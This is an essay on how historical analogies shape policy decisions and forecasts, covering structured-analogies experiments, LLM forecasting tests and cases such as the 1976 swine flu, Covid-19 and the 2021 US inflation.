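The best-known evidence for this view comes from the American debate over war with Iraq in January 1991. In *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, Taylor and Rourke (1995) examined how the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected members of Congress. They concluded that ideology and party determined members' choices, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify those choices afterwards. The House authorised force by 250 votes to 183, with all but three Republicans in favour (Council on Foreign Relations, *TWE Remembers*). The public surveys described earlier found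 a similarly strong link between party and whether people chose the Second World War or Vietnam as a model for Iraq.

The finding has limits. Democrats split, 86 for war and 179 against, so party left much of their vote unexplained. Ideology may also consist partly of lessons people have drawn from history. If Vietnam made someone reluctant to use force years before 1991, a study that attributes the vote to ideology will miss Vietnam's influence. Congress also voted more than five months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, when both analogies had long been in the newspapers. An analogy could matter a great deal in the first days after a shock but hardly at all by the time of a vote.

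Presidents' selective use of Munich is further evidence that they cite it to justify their choices. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* reports that presidents avoided the analogy when they saw a serious risk of war with the Soviet Union or China. Eisenhower did not invoke it when the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, a case of aggression against a weaker country, probably because he did not want to intervene. But a president who took Munich seriously could also have decided that nuclear weapons made resisting aggression by force too dangerous. In Khong's terms, the analogy would still have defined the situation, but the dangers would have ruled out the response.

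Mumford argues more broadly that since the attacks of 2001, analogies chosen to fit an ideology have increasingly replaced analogies used to reason about decisions. He notes that supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, its opponents compared the war with Vietnam, and commentators compared the Arab uprisings of 2011 with the revolutions of 1989. These are good examples of persuasion, but they don't establish a trend, which would require a comparison with earlier decades. Mumford's own example of Eden in 1956 shows that the practice is not new.

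He also cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who compared Islamist extremism with fascism soon after the attacks. Fukuyama reasoned that fascism had died because its enemies destroyed Germany, and that the defeat of Osama bin Laden and the Taliban would make their movement much less appealing. His argument was a forecast as well as a justification. American forces removed the Taliban in 2001 and killed bin Laden in 2011, but in 2014 the Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria and drew recruits from many countries.

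### Do analogies persuade the public?

If analogies persuaded people, leaders would have a good reason to add them to decisions they had already made. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans to test whether analogies persuade people. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the final article as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026).

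Participants read about an invented crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. Everyone given the same scenario read the same response, but some also read an analogy the president used to defend it. In one scenario, China invaded Taiwan, and the president responded with force and cited Munich. In another, China built a military base in Panama, and the president ordered a blockade and cited the Cuban missile crisis.

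On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points. It raised the share who thought well of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points. This larger effect suggests that a leader can gain from an analogy by looking well informed, even if the analogy doesn't improve anyone's forecast. The effect on views of the strategy was generally similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves.

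Not every analogy worked. In a nuclear crisis with Iran, the president chose a limited strike and cited either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he had not tried to overthrow the government. Neither analogy had a significant effect. Blair and colleagues think this is because the wars counted against the option he rejected but did not directly support the one he chose. A story of American success in Bosnia was no more or less persuasive than a version in which the United States had acted too late.

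These gains came from comparing an analogy with no explanation. The third experiment, which returned to Taiwan, also compared the analogy with other justifications. The analogy did better than a president's gut feeling, but there was no detectable difference between it and the advice of experts from the Defense and State Departments. Citing expert advice therefore seems to work as well for presidents who want to persuade.

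Blair and colleagues suggest that leaders may still use analogies because analogies help them decide, as Khong argued, or because leaders overestimate how well analogies persuade others. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because participants judged a president's decision rather than making their own.

### When there is no close precedent

Houghton (1996), in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations*, argues that people may rely on analogies even when nothing similar has happened before, which is when analogies should be least useful. His example is the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979 when students seized the American embassy in Tehran. No modern government had backed the long imprisonment of an embassy's staff in this way.

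President Jimmy Carter's advisers used cases that matched only part of the problem. Vance, by then secretary of state, favoured patient negotiation and pointed to the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Its crew came home after eleven months. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought of Entebbe, the airport in Uganda where Israeli commandos rescued more than 100 hostages in 1976.

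Carter tried negotiation first, then a rescue in April 1980. The force never reached Tehran because too many helicopters broke down. Eight servicemen died in a collision at a desert landing site after the commander had called off the mission. The rescuers at Entebbe had been able to land beside the hostages, who were in an airport terminal, but the Americans in Tehran were in the middle of a hostile city, hundreds of miles inland. The forecast depended on this difference, although the planners knew about it and designed the mission around it. The hostages came home in January 1981 after 444 days, which was closer to what Vance had expected.

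The students also had a precedent in the 1953 coup, when the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister and strengthen the shah's hold on power. In October 1979 Carter let the exiled shah into the United States for medical treatment. Middle East Quarterly's *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006), a review of Houghton's later book, lists several possible motives for the seizure, including ideology, a wish to trade the hostages for the shah and fear of an American-backed counterrevolution. Houghton's article *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) argues that fear of "another 1953" was especially decisive. The analogy was easy to believe because the shah and the Americans were involved in both cases, but Carter was not planning a coup.

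Vance and Brzezinski also belonged to the same administration and party, so party alone probably doesn't explain why they chose different analogies. But each man's analogies matched the policies he already tended to prefer. Brzezinski was generally more willing to use force, so he may have thought of Entebbe because he wanted a rescue.

Analogies can affect what leaders want as well as how they pursue it. In *Which Lessons Matter?*, Hemmer compared the embassy crisis with President Ronald Reagan's efforts to free Americans held in Lebanon in the 1980s, and found that analogies played somewhat different roles in the two cases. He argued that in the Lebanon case, memories of Tehran helped make the hostages' release a national interest in its own right. Reagan's officials sold weapons to Iran, in what became the Iran–Contra scandal.

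### How to tell cause from justification

The most useful evidence is when an analogy first appears. An analogy that someone used in letters or a diary before taking a position is more likely to have influenced them than one that first appears in a speech defending the position. Ball's 1961 remark passes this test if he remembered it accurately. Bundy had already urged Johnson in January 1965 to consider using more force, so he may have rejected the French analogy five months later to defend that advice.

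Private use of an analogy is weaker evidence that it drove a decision, because officials also try to persuade one another in private. Better evidence would be an official who followed an analogy to an unwelcome conclusion, or who changed policy after a colleague pointed out a flaw in the comparison. Ball spent years pointing out flaws in the Korea analogy, and his colleagues kept their policy. Khong would attribute this to the way people cling to an analogy. Taylor and Rourke's finding suggests instead that the analogy was never the reason for the policy. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a case in which the two predict different outcomes.

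The details of the chosen option can help test whether the Korean analogy or concern for the Great Society shaped the limits on the Vietnam War. If Korea guided officials, they should have been most cautious about actions resembling the 1950 advance towards the Chinese border, such as an invasion of the North, and less worried about actions that were merely expensive or unpopular with voters. If they were protecting the Great Society, they should have avoided anything expensive or conspicuous, wherever it took place. The limits on bombing near China fit the first explanation better, and the refusal to call up the reserves fits the second.

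Experiments could answer part of the question more clearly. In the four by Ghilani and colleagues, described earlier, giving ordinary people a historical lesson barely changed their predictions. Blair and colleagues suggest repeating their own studies with elite participants. To test Khong's claim, the participants would also have to receive a randomly assigned analogy and then choose a policy themselves, before anyone asked them to defend their choice.

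## How often forecasts made from analogies have been right

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of forecasts from analogies that were wrong and the total number made. Famous cases like Suez provide only the first. Ten well-known failures are half of all cases if people made 20 such forecasts, but only 2% if they made 500. Successful analogies are also less well documented, since few people write books about a precedent that correctly suggested a crisis would pass.

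*The Use of Historical Analogies to Make Sense of Novel Events* (Axelrod and Forster, 2013) comes closest to a full list of analogies made after shocks. It records the historical analogies in selected newspapers from five countries during the first seven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2008 attacks in Mumbai and the start of the 2011 protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Axelrod and Forster chose the articles by keyword, so the list should include analogies that have since been forgotten. They did not record whether the analogies proved right, and nobody appears to have published a dataset that records this. Scoring their list would mean leaving out the analogies that implied no outcome, then deciding what each of the others predicted and by when.

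*Event Signature Transfer* (2026) has a similar gap. It tests a way of forecasting the effects of events such as hurricanes and strikes from similar past events. The researchers chose the twelve test episodes themselves and looked at the outcomes, and they say the results do not show how often the method helps. They recommend a shared set of test cases, with forecasters fixing their settings before the outcomes are revealed.

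The best substitute for a failure rate after shocks comes from experiments in which researchers choose the cases first and then count every forecast.

### The structured analogies procedure

The forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong ran the first experiment of this kind on analogies. Before the experiment, they searched the literature and wrote to more than 800 specialists but found almost no earlier evidence. The most relevant study, from 1994, asked 123 people to estimate when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less over-optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the assignment.

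Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast from analogies stop searching once they find one that supports their view. Their procedure, called structured analogies, has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
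3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives the forecast with a fixed rule. In the experiment, the rule was to take the outcome of the analogy the expert had rated most similar.

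They used a rule because they thought experts had useful information but were unreliable at combining it.

In one completed questionnaire, about a hostile bid for a telecommunications company, the expert listed as analogies a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The expert matched the bank takeover to the outcome "succeeded at, or close to" the price offered, so that outcome became the forecast. Such matches can be strained. The same expert matched the merger of government agencies to a takeover at a substantial premium, although government agencies have no share price.

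### Eight disguised conflicts

The researchers wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, each no longer than two pages, and disguised those that had already ended. They discarded the responses in eight cases where an expert recognised the conflict. For each conflict, experts chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some used structured analogies, and others used unaided judgement, with no instructions on how to forecast.

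Five people who knew what had happened rated how well each option matched the actual outcome. The option with the highest median rating counted as correct, and a forecast of any other option counted as wrong, however close it was.

| Conflict | Right by guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 27% |
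| Professional players demand 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contests the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer considers investing in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket chain considers a new sales arrangement | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries near war over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

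Unaided experts' forecasts were wrong 68% of the time, hardly better than the 72% expected from guessing. Forecasts made with structured analogies were wrong 54% of the time. These rates count only wrong forecasts, so an expert who chose a poor analogy but got the right answer by luck counted as a success.

Green and Armstrong tested whether the gain could be due to chance. If the method made no difference, each conflict's gap would be equally likely to favour either side, giving 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns. With the rounded gaps in the table, 11 of these patterns, or about 4%, have an average gain at least as large as the real one, which matches the figure they report. Their test is one-tailed, so it counts only patterns that favour structured analogies. Counting equally large losses too would double the number of patterns to 22, or about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold.

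Most of the gain also comes from two conflicts, the players' pay dispute and the dam. Without them, the averages are 31% for unaided experts and 36% for structured analogies.

### One analogy or several

The results varied with how many analogies an expert could recall and how well the expert knew them.

| Forecasts | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who could think of no analogy | 44 | 34% | 66% |
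| Rule applied to one analogy | 53 | 38% | 62% |
| Rule applied to two or more analogies | 44 | 56% | 44% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% | 40% |
| Experts who contradicted their own analogies | 22 | 25% | 75% |
| Rule applied to those same experts' analogies | 22 | 45% | 55% |

Someone who responds to a shock with a single precedent is most like the experts with one analogy. Those experts were wrong 62% of the time, only slightly less often than experts who could think of none.

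The advantage of having two or more analogies is harder to interpret. The rule used only the highest-rated analogy, so averaging cannot explain the advantage. The extra analogies may have given the expert a better one to choose, but experts who can recall several cases may also know more. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 analogies at once, including taking the most common outcome, and each was right 39% or 40% of the time. These results are not evidence against using base rates, because a few cases that experts happened to recall are not a reference class.

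Direct experience seemed to help too. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the analogies came from the experience of the experts or people close to them, compared with 37% when they came from third-party accounts. Vivid personal memories can mislead people about what is typical, as the evidence on availability showed, but they may also contain details that a newspaper account leaves out. The procedure made experts write down differences as well as similarities, which may have made their memories less misleading.

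The 60% figure for experts who had both advantages is based on 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. Even if these forecasts were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way.

Experts also predicted the outcome themselves after listing their analogies, and 42% of these predictions were right. Most of the improvement over unaided judgement therefore came without the rule, though the improvement could be due to chance. In the 22 cases where experts went against their own analogies, following the rule would have given about four more correct forecasts. This difference is small but fits other evidence. Kelly and Simmons (2015), in *People can take the outside view*, argue that people can use what usually happens as a guide but don't want to.

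### Experience and confidence

*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared the unaided experts with university students who forecast the same eight conflicts. The experts were right 32% of the time and the students 29%. The 77 people surveyed about what to expect, including academics and conflict practitioners, had predicted on average that experts would be right 45% of the time and students 30%.

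More experienced experts were not more accurate. Those with less than five years of experience in conflict management were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. The less experienced experts also did slightly better when they used structured analogies. More confident forecasts were not more accurate either. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a release about the published study, 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and 35 low-confidence ones were right 41% of the time.

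One explanation is that forecasters learn little from conflicts, because serious ones are rare and differ from each other, the results arrive late, and the parties may release misleading information. Experts may also resist evidence that they were wrong when they do get it. Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades measuring expert forecasts, studied how experts react when events seem to confirm or contradict their predictions (*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*). According to Green and Armstrong's summary, he found that experts have excellent defences against such evidence. This is also a reason not to let commentators score their own analogies.

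The study also tested a quick version of the outside view. Some students imagined 100 situations like the one described and estimated how many would end in each way, while others chose the most likely outcome. Both groups were right 33% of the time. Imagining similar cases evidently doesn't give people the information that real cases contain.

Tetlock's own main study was much larger. According to a press account quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010), 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics made 82,361 predictions over two decades, and the vast majority did worse than chance. Tetlock gives a milder summary in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. He rejects the idea that subject experts are useless, but says they know less than they think on some questions and struggle to beat simple extrapolation or a chimpanzee throwing darts on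 others.

How much expertise helps also depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

The experts could reason however they liked, so these figures don't measure how often analogies fail. They show that unaided expert judgement is a low standard of comparison, and analogies that fail more than half the time may still do better.

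### How far the eight conflicts can be trusted

Eight conflicts are too few to show which kinds of situation suit the method. Only 1.3% of the people contacted took part, and the researchers did not assign them to methods at random. They sent most later participants the analogies version because it took more work and drew fewer replies. People willing to do the extra work may have been better forecasters.

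The researchers also moved experts who couldn't think of an analogy into the unaided group, so the 46% covers only those who could. Counting everyone who was asked for analogies gives roughly 42%, against about 31% for the experts who were never asked. This calculation ignores differences in which conflicts each group forecast, but it suggests that the regrouping did not create the advantage.

Participants who worked alone spent a median of 30 minutes, and those who consulted others spent 45 but were no more accurate. Someone with two days could check facts that these experts had to recall, which might lower the failure rate.

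Other differences suggest a higher failure rate after a shock. Strikes, takeover bids and pay disputes have many precedents, but a shock may have no close ones. The experts also chose from a list that included the correct answer, while people forecasting after a shock may not think of what eventually happens. The disguises also removed names and places, which can bring a superficially similar event to mind. On balance, forecasts from analogies probably fail more than 54% of the time after a shock, at least on questions with as many possible answers as the experts' questions had, but nobody has measured how much more.

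In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasts based on similar disputes (structured analogies) were right 45% of the time. Simulated interaction, in which people role-play the parties' decisions, was more accurate, at 62%.

### Later tests

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues tested a simpler version in which experts listed and rated analogies but made the forecast themselves. The 55 experts forecast the results of two government schemes in a European Union country. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety and paid for two months of broadband.

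Twenty experts used unaided judgement and 20 used analogies. Ten used the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, see a summary of the group's forecasts and then revise their own. The last five met over dinner, discussed their analogies and agreed on a forecast. The table shows the average error for each of the first three groups and the error of the dinner group's single forecast. Errors are in percentage points unless given in weeks.

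| Question | Actual result | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students who bought a laptop | 87% | 10.1 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Time until half the students joined | 3.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Share of parents trained | 52.2% | 24.5 | 21.3 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Share of parents certified | 31.3% | 17.6 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
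| Share of parents who took the broadband | 15.0% | 21.9 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 15.1 |

Overall, the analogies group was 8.4% more accurate than the unaided group, but it did worse on two of the five questions. Its members recalled only about one analogy per scheme on average. Both groups also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On average, these contained it only 36% of the time in the analogies group and 38% in the unaided group, so recalling analogies did not make people more realistic about their uncertainty.

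An improvement of 8.4% could easily come from differences between the people in each group. The Delphi group used unaided judgement in its first round and had smaller errors than the unaided group on all but one question. The study divides each error by that of less expert people using unaided judgement, so lower scores are better. Averaged over the five questions, the scores were 0.86 for the unaided group, 0.85 for the analogies group and 0.68 for the Delphi group's first round. The two groups using unaided judgement therefore differed much more from each other than the unaided group did from the analogies group.

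The discussion group's results look impressive, and pooling analogies may be a good idea, but the results come from a single group of five people, all with high expertise. Their individual forecasts, made before the discussion, were worse on four of the five questions.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami's *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* compared the same version of the method with unaided judgement on a disguised European space mission. The 55 semi-experts forecast more accurately with analogies, and more accurately still when they pooled their analogies in groups. The paper also cites a 2018 review by Armstrong and Green in which structured analogies reduced error by 40% on average across ten comparisons from three studies. That is nearly twice the 21% reduction in Armstrong and Green's original experiment, and they invented the method,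 so independent tests would be more useful than another average.

### Comparing analogies with a reference class

In a study of private-equity investments, in which firms buy stakes in companies, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker (*Robust analogizing and the outside view*, 2012). In their second study, on film revenue, a method that combined a reference class with judgements of similarity beat standard statistical models.

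McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group forecast the return on one investment from its details, and the median forecast was about 50%. When the members then looked at similar investments, they found that this was more than double what those had earned. The gap suggests optimism, but the article does not report what the investment earned. It also describes a film studio head who typically forecast revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two, although plenty of data exist for such decisions.

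Computers can apply the same measure of similarity to every past case, so forecasters can't pick a convenient precedent. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) did this for patterns of deaths in armed conflicts, measuring how much one pattern would have to change to become another. Generally, the more alike two patterns were, the more alike the patterns that followed them were. Similarity therefore helps predict what comes next, at least when deaths are already being recorded and the comparison uses thousands of small, repeated events instead of one war. Forecasters have neither advantage when a new kind of shock occurs.

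### Tests with language models

Language models make it possible to test a forecasting instruction on many questions at once. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared 37 added instructions with a plain request for a probability. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

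(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.208 and 0.227.

Telling the models to reason by analogy improved their score by 0.002, and telling them to start from the base rate improved it by 0.011. Neither gain was statistically significant. The models were all from 2024 and much weaker than today's, and many of the questions concerned routine matters such as temperatures and interest rates. The result suggests that asking for analogies does little by itself to improve forecasts. Similarly, Green and Armstrong found only a small difference between experts who had one analogy and those who had none.

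Newer models can also rely too heavily on past patterns. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting tools, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that had to estimate the chance that the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and the end of 2025. The EU had done so every two or three months that year, and the agent answered 95%, but no amendment followed. The September package had been a complete overhaul timed to an October deadline, which removed the reason for another amendment. The agent had found this information but dismissed it because a pause would break the pattern.

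The forecast was wrong, and so was its reasoning, because the condition that had produced the earlier amendments no longer held. FutureSearch found the case by looking through bad forecasts. It says it has seen this error more often than the opposite one, but gives no count of either.

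## Four shocks, the precedents named at the time, and what followed

The endings of the next four cases are well known, and people remember the precedents partly because most of them turned out badly. So, like Suez, these cases can't give us a failure rate, but they let us trace a precedent from the day someone named it to the prediction it produced, and compare that prediction with what happened.

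### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that samples from two recruits contained a strain similar to the one then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the strain had infected more than 200 soldiers.

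The comparison with 1918 reached the public within about a week of the laboratory result, when the *New York Times* reported on 20 February that the 1918 virus might have returned. In mid-March David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the White House budget director that flu had killed half a million Americans in 1918 and that projections showed this virus killing a million in 1976. The population had roughly doubled since 1918, so the million looks like the earlier death toll adjusted for population growth.

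Sencer and Millar write that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, compared the virus in its presentation with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down 1918, and that one of Mathews's staff raised 1918 in a memo to the White House. Sencer had run the CDC and lost his job after the affair, so he had reason to distance the agency from the scare. But the choice of precedent made a large difference. By current estimates, the 1957 and 1968 pandemics killed about 116,000 and 100,000 Americans, equivalent to between 110,000 and 150,000 deaths in the 1976 population.

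Mathews heard of a vivid new history of the 1918 pandemic, Alfred Crosby's *Epidemic and Peace, 1918*, and sent copies to colleagues in his department, the budget office and the White House.

The scientists had a better reason for concern than the death toll of 1918. They had been able to isolate human flu viruses only since 1933, and in that time they had seen two major new strains, in 1957 and 1968, both of which caused pandemics. But a strain that infected a few hundred people and died out would probably have escaped notice. Six weeks after the outbreak, nobody had found the virus anywhere else. Walter Dowdle, a senior CDC virologist, and his colleagues reasoned that it might still be spreading unseen and reported that a pandemic was possible.

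On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The government stopped the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people who received it.

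The forecast of a million deaths was an outcome failure, and the reasoning behind it was also weak. It relied on a similarity between two viruses as evidence that they were equally deadly, although only one of more than 200 infected soldiers had died. The decision to make a vaccine is easier to defend, since even a 5% chance of 100,000 deaths is worth insuring against. Going ahead with mass injections in October, after eight months without an outbreak, is harder to justify. The programme had no set point at which officials had to re-examine the evidence, and government auditors later recommended building such points into decisions based on very limited data. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote the best-known account, *The Swine Flu Affair*, at the request of Mathews's successor, Joseph Califano, who wanted lessons for the next time.

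The affair then became a precedent itself. When a different swine flu virus appeared in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) cited the "overwrought reaction" of 1976 and raised the question of whether the government would repeat its mistakes. The 2009 virus did cause a pandemic, though a fairly mild one.

### Covid-19, 2020

China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Most forecasters and governments compared the new disease with either influenza or SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, killed nearly 800 and then disappeared.

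Britain had chosen influenza as its precedent years earlier. Its 2011 pandemic strategy was written for flu and assumed that nobody could contain a new virus for long. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that pandemic flu might make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It estimated that an "emerging infectious disease", a category that fit diseases like SARS, might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

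Covid fit neither category. It killed an estimated 230,000 people in the UK, according to The National (2024), which is well inside the range for flu and more than 2,000 times the worst case for a new disease. But it passed from person to person more slowly than flu. Someone with flu typically infects the next person within about three days, while in early 2020 the gap for Covid was about five, which gave health workers more time to trace and isolate contacts. The British action plan of 3 March drew on the preparations for flu, and on 12 March the government stopped trying to trace contacts in the community.

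The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that planners could have foreseen one caused by a coronavirus. In 2016 health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, but the national strategy still centred on flu. This was a reasoning failure, because the planners had a better precedent and did not use it. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the inquiry's view that better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage. Many countries with different plans also lost large numbers of people in 2020, so we can't be sure how much a better British plan would have helped.

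Economists used SARS as a precedent for Covid-19. Warwick McKibbin, who had helped estimate that SARS cost the world about $40 billion, suggested in late January 2020 that the new virus could cost three or four times as much, up to $160 billion. China's share of the world economy had grown about fourfold since 2003, so the adjustment was reasonable but incomplete. On 22 February the International Monetary Fund expected the outbreak to take only about 0.1 percentage points off global growth, assuming China's economy would be back to normal by the second quarter.

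The fund had forecast in January that the world economy would grow by 3.3% in 2020, but it shrank by about 3%. The gap is worth more than $5 trillion, at least 30 times McKibbin's figure. Scaling up the cost of SARS corrected for the size of China's economy, but the forecast depended mostly on an assumption carried over from SARS, that health authorities would contain the disease within a few months.

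On 2 March McKibbin and Roshen Fernando published seven scenarios instead of one comparison. They calculated that if the disease spread worldwide, the loss would be between $2.3 trillion and about $9 trillion. The actual loss was inside that range, partly by luck, because these scenarios assumed at least 15 million deaths in the first year, several times as many as occurred. Giving a range was still an improvement on scaling up SARS, and it came only about five weeks later.

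SARS and MERS were much more useful precedents for some governments. Taiwan had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and on the day China reported the Wuhan cluster, Taiwanese officials began boarding planes from the city to check passengers. After 38 people died of MERS in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law to let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first Covid test on 4 February 2020. By the end of that year, Taiwan had recorded seven Covid deaths and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK. The UK had about 60 times as many deaths per person as South Korea.

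Other countries fit this pattern less well. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, yet Canada recorded more than 15,000 Covid deaths in 2020. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS and recorded 25. Islands that closed their borders early had an advantage regardless of their experience with earlier epidemics, and South Korea is almost an island because its land border is shut. Experience probably helped most where governments had turned it into laws, test kits and trained staff.

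SARS was therefore a poor guide to how the outbreak would end, and a better but still imperfect guide to what governments should do. SARS patients mostly infected others after they fell ill, so checking for fever caught most of the infectious people, but Covid patients often infected others before they had any symptoms.

### US inflation, 2021

In the decade before the pandemic, American inflation was usually below the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Prices then rose 5% in the year to May 2021 and 5.4% in the year to June, according to Conversable Economist (2021). Few forecasters had expected this.

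The White House's *Pandemic Prices* (2021), published in April, warned that there were few historical parallels, but listed the end of the Second World War among the times when inflation had risen briefly. On 6 July, *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode* (Rouse, Zhang and Tedeschi 2021), written for the president's Council of Economic Advisers, made the comparison more definite. It listed the six periods since the war in which inflation had reached 5% and looked for those that combined supply problems with a rush of spending after a time of restraint. The years 1946 to 1948 fitted best. During the war, factories had switched from consumer goods to weapons, and families had saved because they could not buy things. When it ended, families rushed to buy cars and refrigerators.

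Rouse and colleagues also named price controls as the main difference. Wartime controls had held prices about 30% below where they would otherwise have been, so prices jumped when the controls ended. The United States had no such controls during Covid. The economists concluded that inflation "could quickly decline once supply chains are fully online" and spending levelled off. They gave no date, and they wrote that no single episode was a perfect template.

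Inflation kept rising for another year, to 9.1% in June 2022, and then fell to 3.0% by June 2023. It was at 5% or more for 23 months. This was close to what had happened in the 1940s, but the decline was slower than the post had led readers to expect. The table gives the length of each episode, calculated from the dates in the post and including both the first and last months.

| Episode | Cause named in the post | Months |
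|---|---|---|
| July 1946 to October 1948 | End of price controls, shortages, pent-up demand | 28 |
| December 1950 to December 1951 | Korean War buying | 13 |
| March 1969 to January 1971 | Booming economy | 23 |
| April 1973 to October 1982 | Two oil shocks | 115 |
| April 1989 to May 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 26 |
| July to August 2008 | Oil prices | 2 |
| *May 2021 to March 2023* | | *23* |

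The six earlier episodes lasted a median of 24.5 months. Anyone who had ignored the causes and used the median would have come within two months of the right answer. Some of that is luck, since six cases that range from two months to almost ten years cannot support a precise forecast. The causes in the post are not all reliable either, since it attributes the episode that began in April 1989 to the invasion of Kuwait, which took place in August 1990. Still, only the 2008 episode, caused by a brief jump in the price of oil, gave any reason to expect high inflation to end within a few months.

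The post-war comparison got the length of the inflation about right, but the forecast drawn from it was more hopeful than the history supported. The text that made the comparison says that the post-war inflation took two years to end and that a mild recession followed.

The rival precedent was the 1970s. DT Next's *Recovery Patterns* (2021), published four days after the council's post, described heavy government spending, supply shocks and rising wages in both periods. It also described important differences, such as the years of rising prices that came before the runaway inflation of the 1970s. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said he did not expect anything like the 1970s, in remarks quoted in CBPP's *Recent Inflation Is No Reason to Pare Back Needed Investments*.

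Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, had warned in February 2021 that President Biden's spending plans could set off inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. He was right, and well ahead of most economists. In June 2022 he went further and forecast the cost of bringing inflation down. He said that it would take two years of 7.5% unemployment, five years of 6%, or one year of 10%. These amount to the same thing, because each adds up to five points of unemployment above a normal rate of 5%, counted over the years:

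2 × (7.5 − 5) = 5 × (6 − 5) = 1 × (10 − 5) = 5

The forecast relied on earlier episodes in which the Federal Reserve had brought inflation down, above all the one under Paul Volcker, who became chair in 1979. Unemployment reached 10.8% during that episode. Summers and two co-authors recalculated the old inflation figures with today's method of measuring housing costs and found that returning to 2% inflation would require nearly as large a fall as Volcker had achieved.

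Inflation fell by six points in the next twelve months while unemployment stayed below 4%, and unemployment was still below 4.5% at the end of 2024. In Summers's defense, inflation had not settled at 2% even by late 2025, so the job he described was unfinished. But most of the reduction happened without the unemployment he expected, which makes the forecast a clear outcome failure.

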